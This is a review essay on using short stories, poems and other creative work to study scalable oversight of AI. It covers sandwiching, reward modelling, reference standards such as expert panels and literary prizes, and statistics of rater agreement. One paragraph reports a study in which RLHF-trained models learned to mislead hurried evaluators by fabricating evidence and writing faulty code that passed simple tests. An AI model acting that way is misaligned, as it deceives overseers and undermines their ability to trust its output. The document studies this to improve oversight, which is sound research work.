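# Creative tasks as a testbed for overseeing work that cannot be verified

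## Why creative work is used to study oversight

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Many of its experiments use questions with known answers, which make it easy to see whether the supervision worked. Others use fiction, poetry, art or design. A short story has no answer key, but readers, editors and teachers still judge stories, and people with training often reach different verdicts from people without it. An experimenter can therefore have untrained judges supervise a language model, then ask trained judges how well the supervision worked.

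The idea of using creative work to study oversight predates today's chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI system trained to write a fantasy novel. Feedback would be slow because someone would have to read a whole book before scoring it. The paper proposes helper systems for that reader, which would summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, all easier tasks than writing the novel. It also describes a second hypothetical system that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Researchers still pair stories with research in this way, hoping that lessons from one will carry over to the other.

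### How models learn from human judgments

A language model first learns to predict text. It is then as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers need to train it further to make it a useful assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kinds of answer that score well. This lets a limited number of human judgments influence a far larger number of answers.

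Training on verifiable tasks needs no human judge. A program runs tests on code, or compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and the result is the reward. No such check exists for a short story. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, point out that where one does exist, developers can scale up supervision fairly easily.

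When work cannot be verified, the training signal is only as good as the judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) observes that human feedback works very well when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, and asks what happens when a model gives them a million lines of extremely complicated code. Evaluators could not tell whether such code was good or bad, so the reward would measure what looked right to them.

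Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) produced this failure experimentally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers to compare what evaluators approved with what was correct. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training on human feedback, or on an automatic imitation of it, the models won approval more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but their correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to fabricate supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests an evaluator would think of. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.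 The mechanism does not depend on either condition, because the reward favoured whatever evaluators approved, including what they approved by mistake.

Expert judgment can also be scarce. Ye and Benton focus on work that experts can judge well, but not quickly enough or in large enough numbers to keep up with a model in training. If training needs a hundred thousand assessments, an editor who takes twenty minutes per story cannot supply them.

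### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a fuzzy task as one without clear evaluation criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Its example is identifying the objects in an image. It is hard to write down exactly what makes a patch of colour a bus, but people recognise a bus when they see one, so the task is fuzzy but easy to supervise.

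A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence is indirect and the studies behind it share assumptions, so a reviewer can find every piece convincing and still reach the wrong estimate.

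Whether readers err systematically matters when designing an experiment, because adding readers averages out only random errors. If ten readers all lean towards the longer or more ornate text, for instance, ten more with the same bias will make the error look like consensus. Even strong agreement among experts can be weak evidence that they are right. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence for it.

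### Anyone, only experts, nobody

For oversight, it helps to sort work by whether anyone can judge it, only experts can, or nobody can.

Any fluent speaker can judge a limerick, because they can hear whether the lines scan and rhyme and tell whether the last one is funny. The task is fuzzy because people differ about jokes, but a degree in literature would help little in judging it.

A literary short story is closer to the work that only experts can judge. The 2025 blog post *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* argues this using a piece of metafiction by an unreleased model that OpenAI had shown off. Its author had read little metafiction and disliked most of it, and so could not say whether the piece was any good. The post argues that few people read widely in every genre, so the average person is an unreliable judge of any particular one. It also denies that all readers share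 a hidden set of criteria, since what one reader wants from fiction often conflicts with what another wants. That objection applies to experts too, so an experimenter who treats their verdict as the right one is choosing one possible reference standard among others.

A long-range research plan comes closest to work that nobody can judge, because its value shows only years later, when it is hard to separate from the effects of many other decisions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried a more modest task: they asked experienced AI safety researchers to score short research proposals, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal in a pair. Before any discussion, the estimate was 53%, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs and the team had kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs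 of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. So experts can sort some proposals fairly consistently, but they can't do so for a great many others. Even the 77% figure measures only how often researchers agree, not whether the proposal they prefer would have led to better research.

Experiments on oversight need work that only experts can judge, so that a weak judge can fail and the experts can notice. If anyone could judge the work, the weak judge would need no help, and if nobody could, researchers would have no way to find out whether help worked.

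### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, turned this into a research proposal. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways the less capable group can reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. The method is called sandwiching because the model sits between the two groups. Cotra's examples include people who cannot program training a model to write code, and people who know barely any French overseeing a translation from it. Cotra also listed story-writing as a suitable task. GPT-3, then the leading language model, wrote better stories than some people and worse stories than others, which Cotra noted made the method possible.

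Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. They can question the model, train it or check its answers against each other, but they cannot consult an expert or anything an expert has written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts examine the model's work and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the procedure. They want a method dependable enough to use once, without experts, on work that no expert can check.

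Their own trial used short stories, though it tested comprehension rather than literary quality. Participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it through. Working alone, they answered 48.6% correctly. The model alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% with more elaborate prompting, and participants who could question the model about the story scored 76.8%. In published results, careful readers with no time limit scored 93.5%. The results on this task come from only four participants. The team excluded a fifth, who read fast enough to score 89% unaided.

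Two details matter for creative work. First, the questions had correct answers, so Bowman and colleagues could mark the results without experts. That is not possible when the question is whether a story is good. Second, participants found the model helpful with facts but less so with interpretation. When asked for a story's message, it tended to invent things or make too much of a minor detail in the text.

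### Performance gap recovered

To say how well a weak judge did, researchers need a scale. Burns and colleagues introduced one for experiments in which a small model supervises a larger one, and others have since adopted it more widely:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak baseline) / (expert ceiling − weak baseline)

A score of 0 means the method did no better than the weak baseline, and a score of 1 means it did as well as expert supervision would have. The timed story questions predate the measure, but their score would be (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9, or about 0.63, which means that access to the model closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between a hurried reader and a careful one.

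That figure depends heavily on the baseline. If the model's own best score, 66.9%, replaces the unaided readers' score, the result is 9.9 / 26.6, or about 0.37. Either choice is defensible. The larger figure measures how much people gained from the model, while the smaller one measures how much they added to it. Improving on the model has proved hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a follow-up with two studies, found no overall advantage for more structured assistance over simply consulting an already accurate model.

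The fraction also depends on its denominator, the gap between experts and general readers. If the two groups hardly differ on a set of stories, a little noise in the ratings will change the fraction greatly. A high score on one dataset also may not carry over to others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. On chat tasks, they raised the fraction of the gap recovered from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. Their method scored 0.47 on coding and brought no statistically significant improvement on a full-scale production model.

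Ye and Benton apply the measure to both stories and research plans. One small model writes 1,000-word stories, another writes plans for a first experiment, and a stronger model stands in for the human expert in each case. On their scale, zero is the small model's performance before training, and one is its performance after training directly on the expert's scores. When they trained each small model on its own grades, with no expert feedback to improve them, it recovered 8% of that gap on stories and 39% on research plans, so story writing was not the easier case for a weak judge. The comparison is loose because the two cases used different models, and the expert in both was an AI system.

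### What recommends creative work

A story has no answer key, so the standard for judging it has to come from people, as it does when someone oversees research that nobody can verify. Qualified judges of fiction are not hard to find, because universities train writers and publishers employ editors. They can read a short story and give reasons for a verdict within the hour.

Experiments can also measure the gap between expert and general readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of excerpts, one by a human writer and one by an AI system, without saying which was which. Three readers with graduate training in writing judged each pair, as did 19 or 21 college-educated general readers, depending on the condition. All of them chose the excerpt they thought was better written overall and explained their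 choice in two or three sentences. Because both groups judged the same pairs, their judgments can be compared directly. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for anyone else as practice for overseeing work that cannot be verified. Whether creative work is such a task is disputed, and their paper classes writing as easy to supervise.

Finally, mistakes in creative work do little harm. Leike and colleagues remark that a system choosing music has fewer ways to do damage than one cleaning a room, and the same is true of a system writing stories. If weak judges train a model into bad taste, it writes dull fiction, and the researchers can adjust the method and start again. With an overoptimistic safety assessment, by contrast, people could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

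## Choosing the task and what will stand in for a right answer

An experiment on overseeing stories or pictures needs a reference standard, a verdict to treat as right when no true answer is available. The choice of standard depends on the choice of task. Poets can judge poems, but it is less clear who the experts are on an exercise psychologists invented for the laboratory. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a review of how creativity researchers use expert judges, raises the possibility that some such exercises have no appropriate judge. Very simple tasks have a different problem. When the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked artists and non-artists to rate collages, the artists agreed with one another no more than the non-artists did, perhaps because most people know enough about collages to judge one. If so, collages would leave little room to test whether a weak judge can catch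 up with an expert.

The works also have to differ enough in quality. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed most often when proposals had clearly different scores, and the same pattern appears in studies of creative writing.

### Expert panels

The obvious standard is the verdict of people who know the art. Creativity researchers often collect it with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Amabile set out in 1982. Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that "appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", and appropriate observers as people familiar with the field. Cseh and Jeffries describe the guidelines, which amount to this procedure:

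1. Collect works that people made in response to the same task or a similar one.
2. Recruit judges with experience in that art. Amabile's 1982 studies used between three and 21, and a later handbook suggests five to ten.
3. Show each judge the works in a different random order. Give no training and no rubric (a written list of criteria to score against), and let the judges discuss nothing.
4. Ask the judges to rate each work against the others in the set, using their own sense of what is creative. They compare a student's painting with other students' paintings, not with Picasso's.
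5. If the task is new, have the judges also rate technical execution and aesthetic appeal, to check that the creativity scores measure something separate.
6. Calculate how far the judges agree. If agreement is high enough, conventionally .70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, use the ratings to order the works.

The ratings are relative, so they only compare stories within the same set. The best story in a weak set may still be poor. Anyone comparing a model before and after training therefore has to mix the stories from both stages and have the judges rate them as one set.

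At first, researchers mostly used the technique on works made under nearly identical instructions, such as stories about the same drawing. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile tried it on writing from many different school assignments. They mailed 13 judges 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, all from a national collection. Five judges were writers or editors, four taught creative writing and four were psychologists who studied creativity. The judges could sort each kind of writing into three piles, then split each pile in two to get a six-point scale. None discussed the ratings until everyone had finished.

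The consistency of the whole panel was .94 for stories, .96 for narratives and .87 for poems. Larger panels raise that figure, so Baer and colleagues also compared randomly chosen pairs of judges, whose ratings had average correlations of .76, .79 and .66. The technique therefore does not require everyone to write from the same prompt, and an experimenter can use existing writing. But the team attributed the unusually high agreement to the range of ability in a national sample of schoolchildren. Stories from a single language model would probably vary less, so experts would probably agree less about them.

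Baer and colleagues concluded that the ratings were valid, but their data directly show only reliability, which is how far repeated or parallel judgments agree. Validity is how far a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. Amabile's definition makes expert agreement part of what "creative" means, so reliable expert ratings also count as valid. An oversight experiment cannot rely on that definition if it is meant to study work where experts might all be wrong. For example, thirteen judges who learned the same rules in the same writing programmes could agree because of those rules.

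Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018), in *Beyond subjective judgments*, make the related objection that since the judges never state their criteria, the only test of the technique is how well they agree. They also cite the psychologist Carl Rogers, who argued in 1954 that the essence of creative work is its novelty, so nobody has a standard to judge it by. If Rogers was right, a panel will be least dependable on the most original work. Agreement can't establish that a panel's judgments are the right target for a weak judge, but it remains useful evidence because a panel that cannot agree provides no stable target.

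### Hume's true judges

David Hume gave the classic argument for trusting experts on matters of taste in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume observed that people believe beauty exists in the mind of the perceiver, so nobody's response can be false, yet they also find it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He argued that human beings are built to enjoy much the same things, but that few are in a condition to judge well. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of those who have good sense, delicate perception, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice.

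On Hume's account, untrained judges err systematically as well as at random. He argued that someone who has compared few works will admire frivolous beauties that a better-read person would call defects.

Critics have long called Hume's account of taste circular because it defines good art as whatever true judges approve, and seems to define true judges as the people who approve good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume can also identify good works by what has pleased people across many ages and countries. We can derive general rules about what pleases from those works, use the rules to identify people with finer perception, and then have those people judge works with no reputation yet. An experimenter could similarly test candidate judges on little-known works with settled reputations before asking them about new ones. The test would fail if the judges recognised the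 works, and it would favour people who prefer older works.

Experts' verdicts can go out of date too. Hume's other example of an absurd comparison was ranking John Bunyan as Joseph Addison's equal. He thought Addison was far better, which few critics would say now.

Hume himself limited the experts' authority. He observed that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and thought no standard could settle which preference is right. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, goes further and denies that everyone should aim to acquire an ideal critic's taste, because people who perfect their taste could lose their attachments to songs and books that have become part of their lives. The critics may still be right about the books, but an expert panel is a better standard for whether a model's story is well made than for whether a particular person will love it.

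### Survival over time

Lasting reputation can also serve as a standard. Hume noted that Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased readers in Paris and London. Fashion, envy and the author's friends can inflate or depress a reputation for a while, but they are unlikely to push it in the same direction for centuries.

Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, defends a modern version, arguing that if suitable critics in many periods have judged a work excellent, we can often come to know that it is excellent. But Robson draws no conclusion about works that fail the test, because some have been lost and others have suffered from critics' prejudice against the author's sex, race or class.

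This makes the standard awkward to use in a comparison, which needs one work that is reliably better than the other. A famous sonnet and a forgotten one from the same decade are not a reliable pair, because the forgotten one may be just as good. A pair is more reliable if critics in several periods have compared the two works and preferred the same one. Even then, well-read judges may recognise the preferred work, and so may a language model trained on it. The standard also doesn't help with recent writing, including everything produced by today's models.

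### Votes and sales

Popular votes roughly measure how much a particular audience enjoyed something, by counting the people who enjoyed it enough to click. They are easy to collect in large numbers, and the LitBench dataset uses them to compare stories. For a task such as writing jokes or greeting cards, the audience's enjoyment may be exactly what the experimenter wants to measure.

Votes are a poor stand-in for expert judgment when the experiment is about what general readers miss. People often vote after one quick reading, and Hume warned that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. The number of votes also depends on how many people saw the work. Votes and juries do occasionally agree. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes won by works involving AI, records a Japanese web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' award in a 2025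 contest. Its author said AI had generated most of it, and the publisher later cancelled the print edition.

Sales measure quality less directly than votes do, because people usually buy a book before reading it. Sales partly reflect the cover, the price, the advertising and the author's earlier books. They do show that people were willing to pay, which a free vote cannot.

### Literary prizes in 2026

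A prize combines expert judgment with a selection process. The judges have a reason to be careful, and their decisions are public, so experimenters can collect hundreds of them without recruiting anyone.

The selection process can distort the result before the final jury meets. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reread every winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize since 2012 and found that most get to the point within two paragraphs. Kejera argues that this is because prizes and magazines ask first readers, often volunteers, to read hundreds of stories in a short time, and these readers favour stories they can judge quickly. Only one science fiction story had ever won, so winning the prize is weak evidence of how good a science fiction story is compared with others of its kind.

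Final juries can be split as well. In *短篇小說組 評審總評*, the judges' remarks on a Taiwanese short-story prize, the novelist Tsai Su-fen (蔡素芬) reports that three judges chose five winners from 16 finalists and that each judge ranked a different story first. Tsai took this to mean that the winners were about equally good. An experimenter would do better to compare a winner with an entry rejected in the first round than with the runner-up, though the first reader may have rejected that entry by mistake.

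The Hoshi Shinichi award illustrates the uses and limits of prize results as evidence about AI. The Japanese newspaper company Nikkei founded it in 2013 to reward scientific imagination in fiction. In keeping with that purpose, the six members of the 2026 jury included a biologist, an engineering professor and a manga artist as well as a novelist. Under Nikkei's rules, AI can enter if a human guardian or agent can be contacted, and the judges do not see entrants' personal details.

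According to the organisers' announcement, Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026), the Hoshi Shinichi Award received 2,107 entries, of which 491 were partly AI-made, compared with 93 of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the Grand Prix winner.

AI had a part in 23% of the entries and 75% of the general winners. If four winners were drawn at random from a pool with that share of AI-assisted entries, three or more would be AI-assisted only about one time in 24. But this evidence that AI helped depends on how one story is counted. Yu reports that the Grand Prix winner's disclosed use of AI was apparently limited to inventing the name of a fictional disease. If that story counts as human work, two of the four winners were AI-assisted, and two or more would be AI-assisted by chance nearly one time in four.

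The other two winners had used AI more. One described the work as closer to choosing than to writing. The other had ChatGPT produce initial material, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added scientific material. All three stories carry the same label, which presumably covers just as wide a range of AI use among the 491 entries. Those entries include both the general and junior divisions, so the share in the general division alone may have been different. The figures show that judges who did not know the entrants' identities gave prizes to stories written with some help from AI, but they do not show how well AI writes.

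### Known authorship

Some experiments use authorship as the standard. They pair a professional's work with an amateur's, or a human's with a model's, and count a judge as correct for preferring the professional's or the human's. The works don't need to be rated first, and if the records are sound, there is no dispute about who made them. But good writers sometimes produce weak work, and as the title of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* indicates, human authorship no longer guarantees that readers will prefer a text.

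Judges should not see the writers' names. In *Creativity Stereotypes and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2010), 455 students rated 60 poems from a website, either without names or with invented ones. Ratings tended to be higher when a name was attached, whatever race or gender it suggested. The effect was very small, with only five of 33 comparisons statistically significant and differences of at most 0.17 points on the rating scale. A famous name might matter more than these invented ones.

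Disputed authorship is much weaker evidence. In May 2026, critics alleged that AI had written some of that year's winning stories in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Commonwealth Foundation announced in June that it was satisfied no one had used AI to write the winning stories. According to the director-general's statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), staff interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. They did not run the stories through AI detectors, partly because the stories were their authors' unpublished work and partly because detectors cannot settle the question on their own. Kejera adds that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The Foundation has since postponed opening the next prize until January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards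 (The Lagos Review, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*, 2026).

A researcher who had treated the allegations as fact would have labeled human-written stories as AI-written. Disputed cases are also unrepresentative, because people examine winners far more closely than losers, and mostly those winners whose prose already seems odd to them. Even when a writer admits to using AI, the amount can be unclear. Yu records that Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, then put it at about one page in 143. If AI did write a winning story, that would not show that the jury had misjudged it, because the story might be good.

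Experimenters can avoid these problems by producing the works themselves and keeping the prompts and drafts. The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French award for fiction written by language models, now requires entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process, according to Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*.

### Flaws planted on purpose

An experimenter can also add a flaw to a work deliberately and test whether judges notice it. For example, the experimenter could edit a sound story so that a character who died in the second scene answers the telephone in the fifth, then ask judges to choose between the two versions or find the flaw. The known flaw gives the task something close to a right answer. This method suits tests of assistance particularly well, because the experimenter can check whether a tool directed a weak judge to the actual flaw or to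 one that doesn't exist.

Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* that works the same way. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one detects leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. The key proves to everyone else that the men were right, though their palates were just as good before it was found.

Windsor explains that literature rarely offers such proof because a reader perceives much of what is in a poem only by imagining it, so there may be nothing to show a sceptic. Good taste also requires the reader to respond to an ingredient with the appropriate pleasure or displeasure, as well as detect it. A judge could catch every continuity error in a set of stories without knowing which one was moving.

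A planted fault may not make the work worse. Cutting a story's final paragraph, for example, might improve it. Hume thought that Ariosto's poems pleased readers despite their incoherent plots because their other beauties outweighed the faults, and he added that if a supposed fault turns out to please, it is not a fault. Experts should therefore compare the altered and original versions before anyone treats the original as the right answer. Planted flaws also tend to be ones that are easy to insert, such as a dead character talking on the telephone. Finding them is little evidence that a judge would notice that a story has no point.

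### A stronger model in the expert's place

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert was itself an AI model. A model can score thousands of works under identical instructions, so researchers can use it to develop a method before spending money on human experts. The results then measure agreement with that model. If the model overrates ornate prose, a weaker judge who learns to overrate it too will appear to improve. Human experts need to check at least a sample of the model's verdicts before researchers can draw conclusions about human standards.

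### Matching the standard to the task

For most creative tasks, an independent panel is the best main standard, with a second standard to catch some of the panel's mistakes. Interface design is a partial exception, because an experimenter can observe whether people can use the interface.

| Task | Main standard | Useful second standard | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Poets and poetry editors, rating poems against one another | Little-known older poems that critics in several periods have ranked the same way | Experts may agree less than they do on stories |
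| Short story | Fiction writers and editors, working independently | Planted contradictions in plot or point of view | Finding errors is only part of judging a story |
| Illustration | Illustrators and art directors | Votes from the intended audience, if popular appeal is the aim | Votes may reward whatever catches the eye first |
| Interface design | Success and speed of users given set tasks | Designers' ratings, and planted faults such as a mislabelled button | An interface can be easy to use and still unpleasant |

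## Measuring agreement between raters and reading disagreement

Ten editors who score the same thirty stories will produce ten different lists of scores. Some of the difference is noise, as when a tired editor gives a story a score they would not give it next week. Some is private taste, a stable preference peculiar to one person, such as a dislike of stories told in the second person. If ten general readers also score the stories, there may be a group difference too, with the readers as a group preferring different stories from the editors.

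Averaging more people's scores cancels noise. It also cancels individual taste, which the experimenter may or may not want, but it does not remove differences between groups of raters. An experimenter therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement a panel has before using its average as a reference standard, and the usual agreement statistics only partly identify it.

### Kappa, for verdicts in categories

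Suppose two editors each accept or reject 100 stories. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of stories on which they gave the same verdict, but two editors who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formula:

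κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of agreement, and Pe is the share expected by chance, given how often the raters use each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends this to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three of five editors accept a story and two reject it, four of the ten possible pairs agree.

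Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If two editors each accept 50 of 100 stories and agree on 92, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is .84. If each accepts only five and they still agree on 92, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls to .16. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa is still informative, since the editors in the second case have only one accepted story in common. But because kappa depends on the acceptance rate, a kappa from a prize that rejects 95% of its entries is not comparable to one from an experiment where half the stories pass.

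When judges choose between two works shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so percent agreement is easy to convert to kappa. Agreement for the safety researchers in *TASTE* rose from 53% (a kappa of about .06) to 77% (about .54).

Many papers label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", following a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of medical studies, notes that Landis and Koch themselves described these cut-offs as arbitrary.

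### The intraclass correlation, for scores

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally, so a 5 against a 6 is as bad as a 1 against a 6. For numerical scores, researchers use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, divide the variation into three parts. One reflects the works, one reflects how severe each rater is overall, and the remainder combines each rater's particular response to each work with random error. For a single rater's scores:

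intraclass correlation = works / (works + severity + remainder)

For the average of several raters, the experimenter divides severity and remainder by the number of raters, which makes the result larger. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a 2026 study in which three raters scored AI-written medical answers, reports both versions. The figure for accuracy was .25 for one rater and .50 for the average of three, and the figures for overall quality were .52 and .77. A reader who sees only the larger number may overestimate how reliable any one rater is.

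The experimenter must also decide whether differences in severity matter. An editor who marks every story exactly one point below a colleague is consistent with that colleague, though the two never give the same score. If both have read every story and the experimenter only wants a ranking, consistency is enough and the agreement formula can leave severity out. The formula must include severity if a story needs a 4 to pass, or if each judge reads only some of the stories, because a story might then score badly just for having gone to severe judges.

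Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, identify ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient and ask researchers to report which one they used, with a confidence interval. They suggest calling values below .5 poor and values above .9 excellent, but warn that a low value may only mean that the works were too similar. For example, if a judge's errors have a variance of 1 and the quality of the stories has a variance of 3, the judge's reliability is 3 / (3 + 1), or .75. If the experimenter removes the best and worst stories and the variance in quality falls to 0.5, reliability drops to .33, even though the variance of the judge's errors hasn't changed.

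### Coefficient alpha and the Spearman–Brown formula

Creativity researchers usually report coefficient alpha, or Cronbach's alpha. Psychologists devised it for tests with many questions, and here each rater takes the place of a question. It equals the intraclass correlation for consistency, calculated for the panel's average. It estimates how closely this panel's average scores would correlate with those of another panel of the same size and the same kind of people.

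Alpha rises with the size of the panel even if individual raters agree no better. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the relationship:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater (roughly the average correlation between two raters), k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average score. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) note in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that 80 raters whose scores correlate at only .10 will reach an alpha of .90.

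Their own experiment included a task on which people had almost no reason to agree. Ten students, all with different parents, rated how much strangers in photographs resembled their own mother or father. The average correlation between students' ratings was only .08, but alpha was still .48. With 80 such raters, alpha would be close to .90, and a careless reader might conclude that some faces are objectively more like one's parents.

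The same thing happens with judgments of beauty. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* analysed ratings of a large set of photographs. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at .976, but the average correlation between individual raters was only .40.

### Ten poets and 106 students

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether students could replace experts as judges of poetry. They asked 205 college students to spend about ten minutes writing a "SciFaiku", a science-fiction poem modelled on haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students, who took part for course credit, then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Both groups followed the Consensual Assessment Technique and gave no reasons for their ratings.

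Alpha was .935 for the students and .832 for the poets. On those figures the students look like the more reliable judges, but there were more than ten times as many of them. Turning the Spearman–Brown formula round gives the reliability of one rater:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

- One poet: .832 / (10 − 9 × .832) = .33
- One student: .935 / (106 − 105 × .935) = .12

Putting the student figure back into the formula with ten raters gives about .575, which is what Kaufman and colleagues report for a panel of ten students. They also report an adjusted figure of .804 for the poets. This is odd because there were already ten poets, so adjusting to ten should have changed nothing. The calculations here use .832.

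About 37 students would be as reliable as the ten poets, so a researcher who cared only about reliability could save money by recruiting 40 students. But the two groups' average scores correlated at just .216.

Noise in either average lowers such a correlation, so it might explain some of the gap. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives .216 / √(.935 × .832), or about .24, as an estimate of the correlation if both panels were unlimited in size. If students and poets had shared one standard and differed only through noise, the uncorrected correlation would have been about .88.

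The same figures show what recruiting more students could achieve:

| Number of students | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with the ten poets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .12 | .08 |
| 10 | .58 | .17 |
| 37 | .83 | .20 |
| 106 | .94 | .22 |
| 1,000 | .99 | .22 |

Beyond the first few dozen, adding students makes their average rating more stable but brings it hardly any closer to the poets'. By the same arithmetic, one more poet's ratings should correlate at about .52 with the average of the original ten, so a single poet would predict the panel's ratings better than a thousand students would.

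The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. This difference cannot explain the low correlation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. An error in the data might explain part of it. The paper lists 6.88 as the students' highest average rating for a poem, although the scale stopped at 6. The error may have come from the statistical method the researchers used to fill in missing student ratings, or from the table itself. The study also covers only one set of very short poems by people who were mostly not poets, and Kaufman and colleagues suggest that creative-writing teachers might have been better judges of such work than award-winning poets.

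Other groups have matched experts much better. Baer, in *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, cites a comparison in which ratings by teenagers from a summer programme for gifted writers correlated with those of adult experts at .78 for poems and .77 for stories. Experts also don't always agree with one another more than novices do. Dumas, Acar and colleagues, in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?*, describe a study in which expert design engineers agreed less about students' designs than non-experts did, possibly because the engineers had each accumulated different knowledge. An experimenter therefore cannot infer how well two groups match from the agreement within either group, and has to measure the match on the works in question.

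Combining the groups would have hidden the problem. The average of all 116 raters' scores would have correlated at over .99 with the students' average but at about .31 with the poets', even though it included the poets' ratings. Alpha for the combined panel would still have been high.

Kaufman and colleagues compare the students' verdict to a popular film award, which may predict ticket sales better than a jury of directors can. The students' ratings were consistent enough to measure something, but we cannot tell from the study what that was, because nobody gave reasons.

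### Separating noise from taste

A reliability of .12 means that about 88% of the variation in one student's ratings, after adjusting for how harshly each student rated, did not reflect differences between the poems that the students agreed on. That variation might have come from carelessness or from each student's firm but unusual preferences. The poem study cannot distinguish the two because each student rated each poem only once. If a student gives a 6 to a poem that others rate at 3, only a second rating from that student can show whether the 6 reflects a stable preference.

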